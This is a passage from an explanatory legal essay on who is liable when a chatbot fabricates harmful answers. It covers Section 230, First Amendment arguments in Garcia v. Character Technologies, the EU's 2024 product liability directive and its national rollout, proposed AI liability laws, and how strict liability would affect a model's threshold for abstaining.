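Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The protection doesn't cover information that the service is responsible for creating or developing, even in part.

Jess Miers, a lawyer who writes on internet law, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should cover chatbots. In her view, a model responds to a user's request by working on other people's text, much as a search engine does when it produces a snippet. Developers therefore need the same protection that allowed search engines to grow. The opposing view is that the model composes new sentences, so its developer is at least partly responsible for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch leaned toward this view in remarks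 at a Supreme Court hearing the same year, but those remarks were not a ruling.

The law professor Eugene Volokh reached the same conclusion in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an article on defamation by chatbots. He argues that the section protects companies from liability for what others say, which doesn't include false accusations that a program makes up. National Law Review also describes this defense as highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies.

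The case for immunity is especially weak for a confident fabrication. If the chatbot had repeated a wrong dose from a web page, the developer could at least point to the page's author as the source, but nobody else provided "40 mg". As in the Munich case, the claimant has a stronger case because the model made the answer up.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley give a more qualified answer in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They argue that AI output should not be categorically immune, but that both immunity and liability depend on the technical details of the system. They also warn courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage. For example, if the law protected quotations but not summaries, developers would have a reason to build chatbots that copy text from web pages, accurate or not, instead of summarizing it.

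### The First Amendment

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the *Garcia* suit. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* calls the company's defense interesting because it relied on users' right to receive speech instead of claiming the company's own right to publish. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press article carried by the Free Speech Center.

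*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, objects to this. It calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some force. A printed sentence about a drug dose is speech, and it would be odd if the same sentence lost all protection because a program wrote it, since readers have the same interest in seeing it.

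Protection wouldn't end the woman's case, because American law allows people to recover damages for some false statements if the speaker was at fault. She could add that a rule requiring credit for abstention favors no viewpoint, since it applies equally to questions about doses and birthdays. The developer would answer that a court restricts a model's output when it decides when the model must abstain. No court has tested either argument on a fabricated fact, and because *Garcia* settled, that will have to happen in another case.

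### The new European rules

Under EU law, the woman's claim would depend less on the reward. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it as a service over the internet, and it treats the developer as a manufacturer.

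The directive compensates only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes | An overdose after a fabricated dose |
| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Yes | A boiler ruined by invented instructions |
| Loss of data not used for work | Yes | Family photos deleted after a false instruction |
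| Purely financial loss | No | A refund that a chatbot wrongly promised |
| Damage to reputation alone | No | A false accusation of embezzlement |

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so the Munich publishers couldn't have used it. Other national laws still apply to losses it leaves out.

The woman's greatest uncertainty is that the directive covers software but excludes information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a similar question under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer would argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of mistake. The woman would reply that a newspaper prints advice someone wrote, while a chatbot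 generates advice by running, and that the directive's preamble recognizes that software can cause damage "through its execution". Until a court decides, a lawyer couldn't safely promise her either outcome.

If she gets past that problem, she has to show that the chatbot lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, but she doesn't have to present an alternative design. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, including careless use that isn't unreasonable. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, manufacturers are also expected to design algorithms that prevent hazardous behavior. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so she couldn't win just by showing that a rival chatbot, or the next version of the same one, abstains more.

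### Getting at the training records

The directive's rules on evidence would help her most. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A saved conversation, her medical records and the published research on abstention might be enough. The developer may have to compile new documents from existing data, and a court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. She would ask for records such as an internal comparison of two rewards.

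Several presumptions could then help her:

- If the developer fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court does the same if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A developer would argue that an occasional wrong answer is a known limit of chatbots, not a malfunction.
- If she has proved a defect and the harm is of a kind it typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
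- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The last of these was written with AI in mind. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of complexity, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. It contrasts this lighter burden with national standards of proof, which often require a high degree of probability. The developer can rebut every presumption, for instance by showing that it tested the model for invented doses and that the model rarely produces them.

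The developer could also use the "development risk" defense, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The research on guessing makes that defense very difficult for a new model. Under the directive, the choice of reward would probably matter most to this defense. The developer's terms of service wouldn't protect it, because a contract can't limit this liability. A court could still reduce the woman's compensation if she was at fault herself.

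The new directive doesn't cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a paid product can be liable for the result. It applies only to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A chatbot already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive unless its developer substantially modifies it. An ordinary update that only made the model more cautious probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, since the new directive's general definition requires a change in the nature of the hazard or an increase in risk.

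### Where the directive has become national law

EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws by December 9, 2026, and many are late. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries were under way, and 13, including France and Spain, reported no significant progress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) also lists Lithuania as having adopted its law. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, although its government says it will meet the deadline.

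*Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced that the Bundestag would vote on Germany's new product liability law on October 8. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), confirmed that the law passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules apply in Germany from December 9.

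The result could depend on where the woman lives. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft also has no development-risk defense, while Germany's keeps it. In a country that misses the deadline, she couldn't simply sue the developer under the directive, because it doesn't apply directly.

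EU directives no longer bind Britain, but its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products there too. The consultation runs until January 2027, and a final report is expected late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### Proposals for AI liability laws

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about some AI systems and to link a company's fault to what its system produced. It could have helped with losses that product liability does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

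In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right considers the AI Act sufficient. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that, since September 30, 2026, Italy's own rules have allowed people harmed by an AI system to seek disclosure of evidence and benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation.

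In the United States, the closest counterpart is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* explains that the bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. That would settle the argument over whether they are products or services. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists four grounds for a claim: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise and a product that was dangerous when sold. A claimant would still have to prove causation.

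Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that state attorneys general could also sue, and that the act would cover harm from before it passed. The act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill gained two more sponsors in March 2026 but is not known to have passed either chamber. As of June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills.

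### The case against strict liability

None of these laws would make a developer pay for every false answer. Even the EU directive requires a defect. Some people would prefer a stricter rule, because users can't inspect a model's training, while its developer can improve it, insure against errors and spread the cost over millions of customers.

The main objection is that such a rule would make models abstain too much. Liability works like a penalty in a scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 to a user and a wrong one does $3 of harm on average. The model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. But if the developer earns only 5 cents from a correct answer and pays the full $3 for a wrong one, it does best by having the model answer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. Users would lose many answers that were worth having. If the developer faced no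 liability and lost no customers over errors, it would do best by having the model always answer.

The court in *Winter* similarly worried that liability without fault for the content of books would discourage people from sharing ideas. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court had already ruled out such liability for defamation on matters of public concern.

Volokh's article proposes a middle course for defamation, in which people could sue a company that keeps producing a false accusation after they have reported it, or that negligently left out a reasonable safeguard. One of his examples is software that checks whether a quotation exists before attributing it to a newspaper. A reward for abstention could be another safeguard, though he was not writing about rewards. The right to sue after reporting an error wouldn't have helped the woman who took the wrong dose, since nobody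 could have reported the answer before the model gave it.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that trained its model to answer only above a reasonable threshold would owe nothing for the remaining errors. That removes the reason to set the threshold at 98%, but a judge or jury would have to decide what threshold was reasonable for a product that answers questions about both heart drugs and film trivia. And if the developer had chosen 75% and the model was still wrong, the woman would have to pay her own hospital bill.
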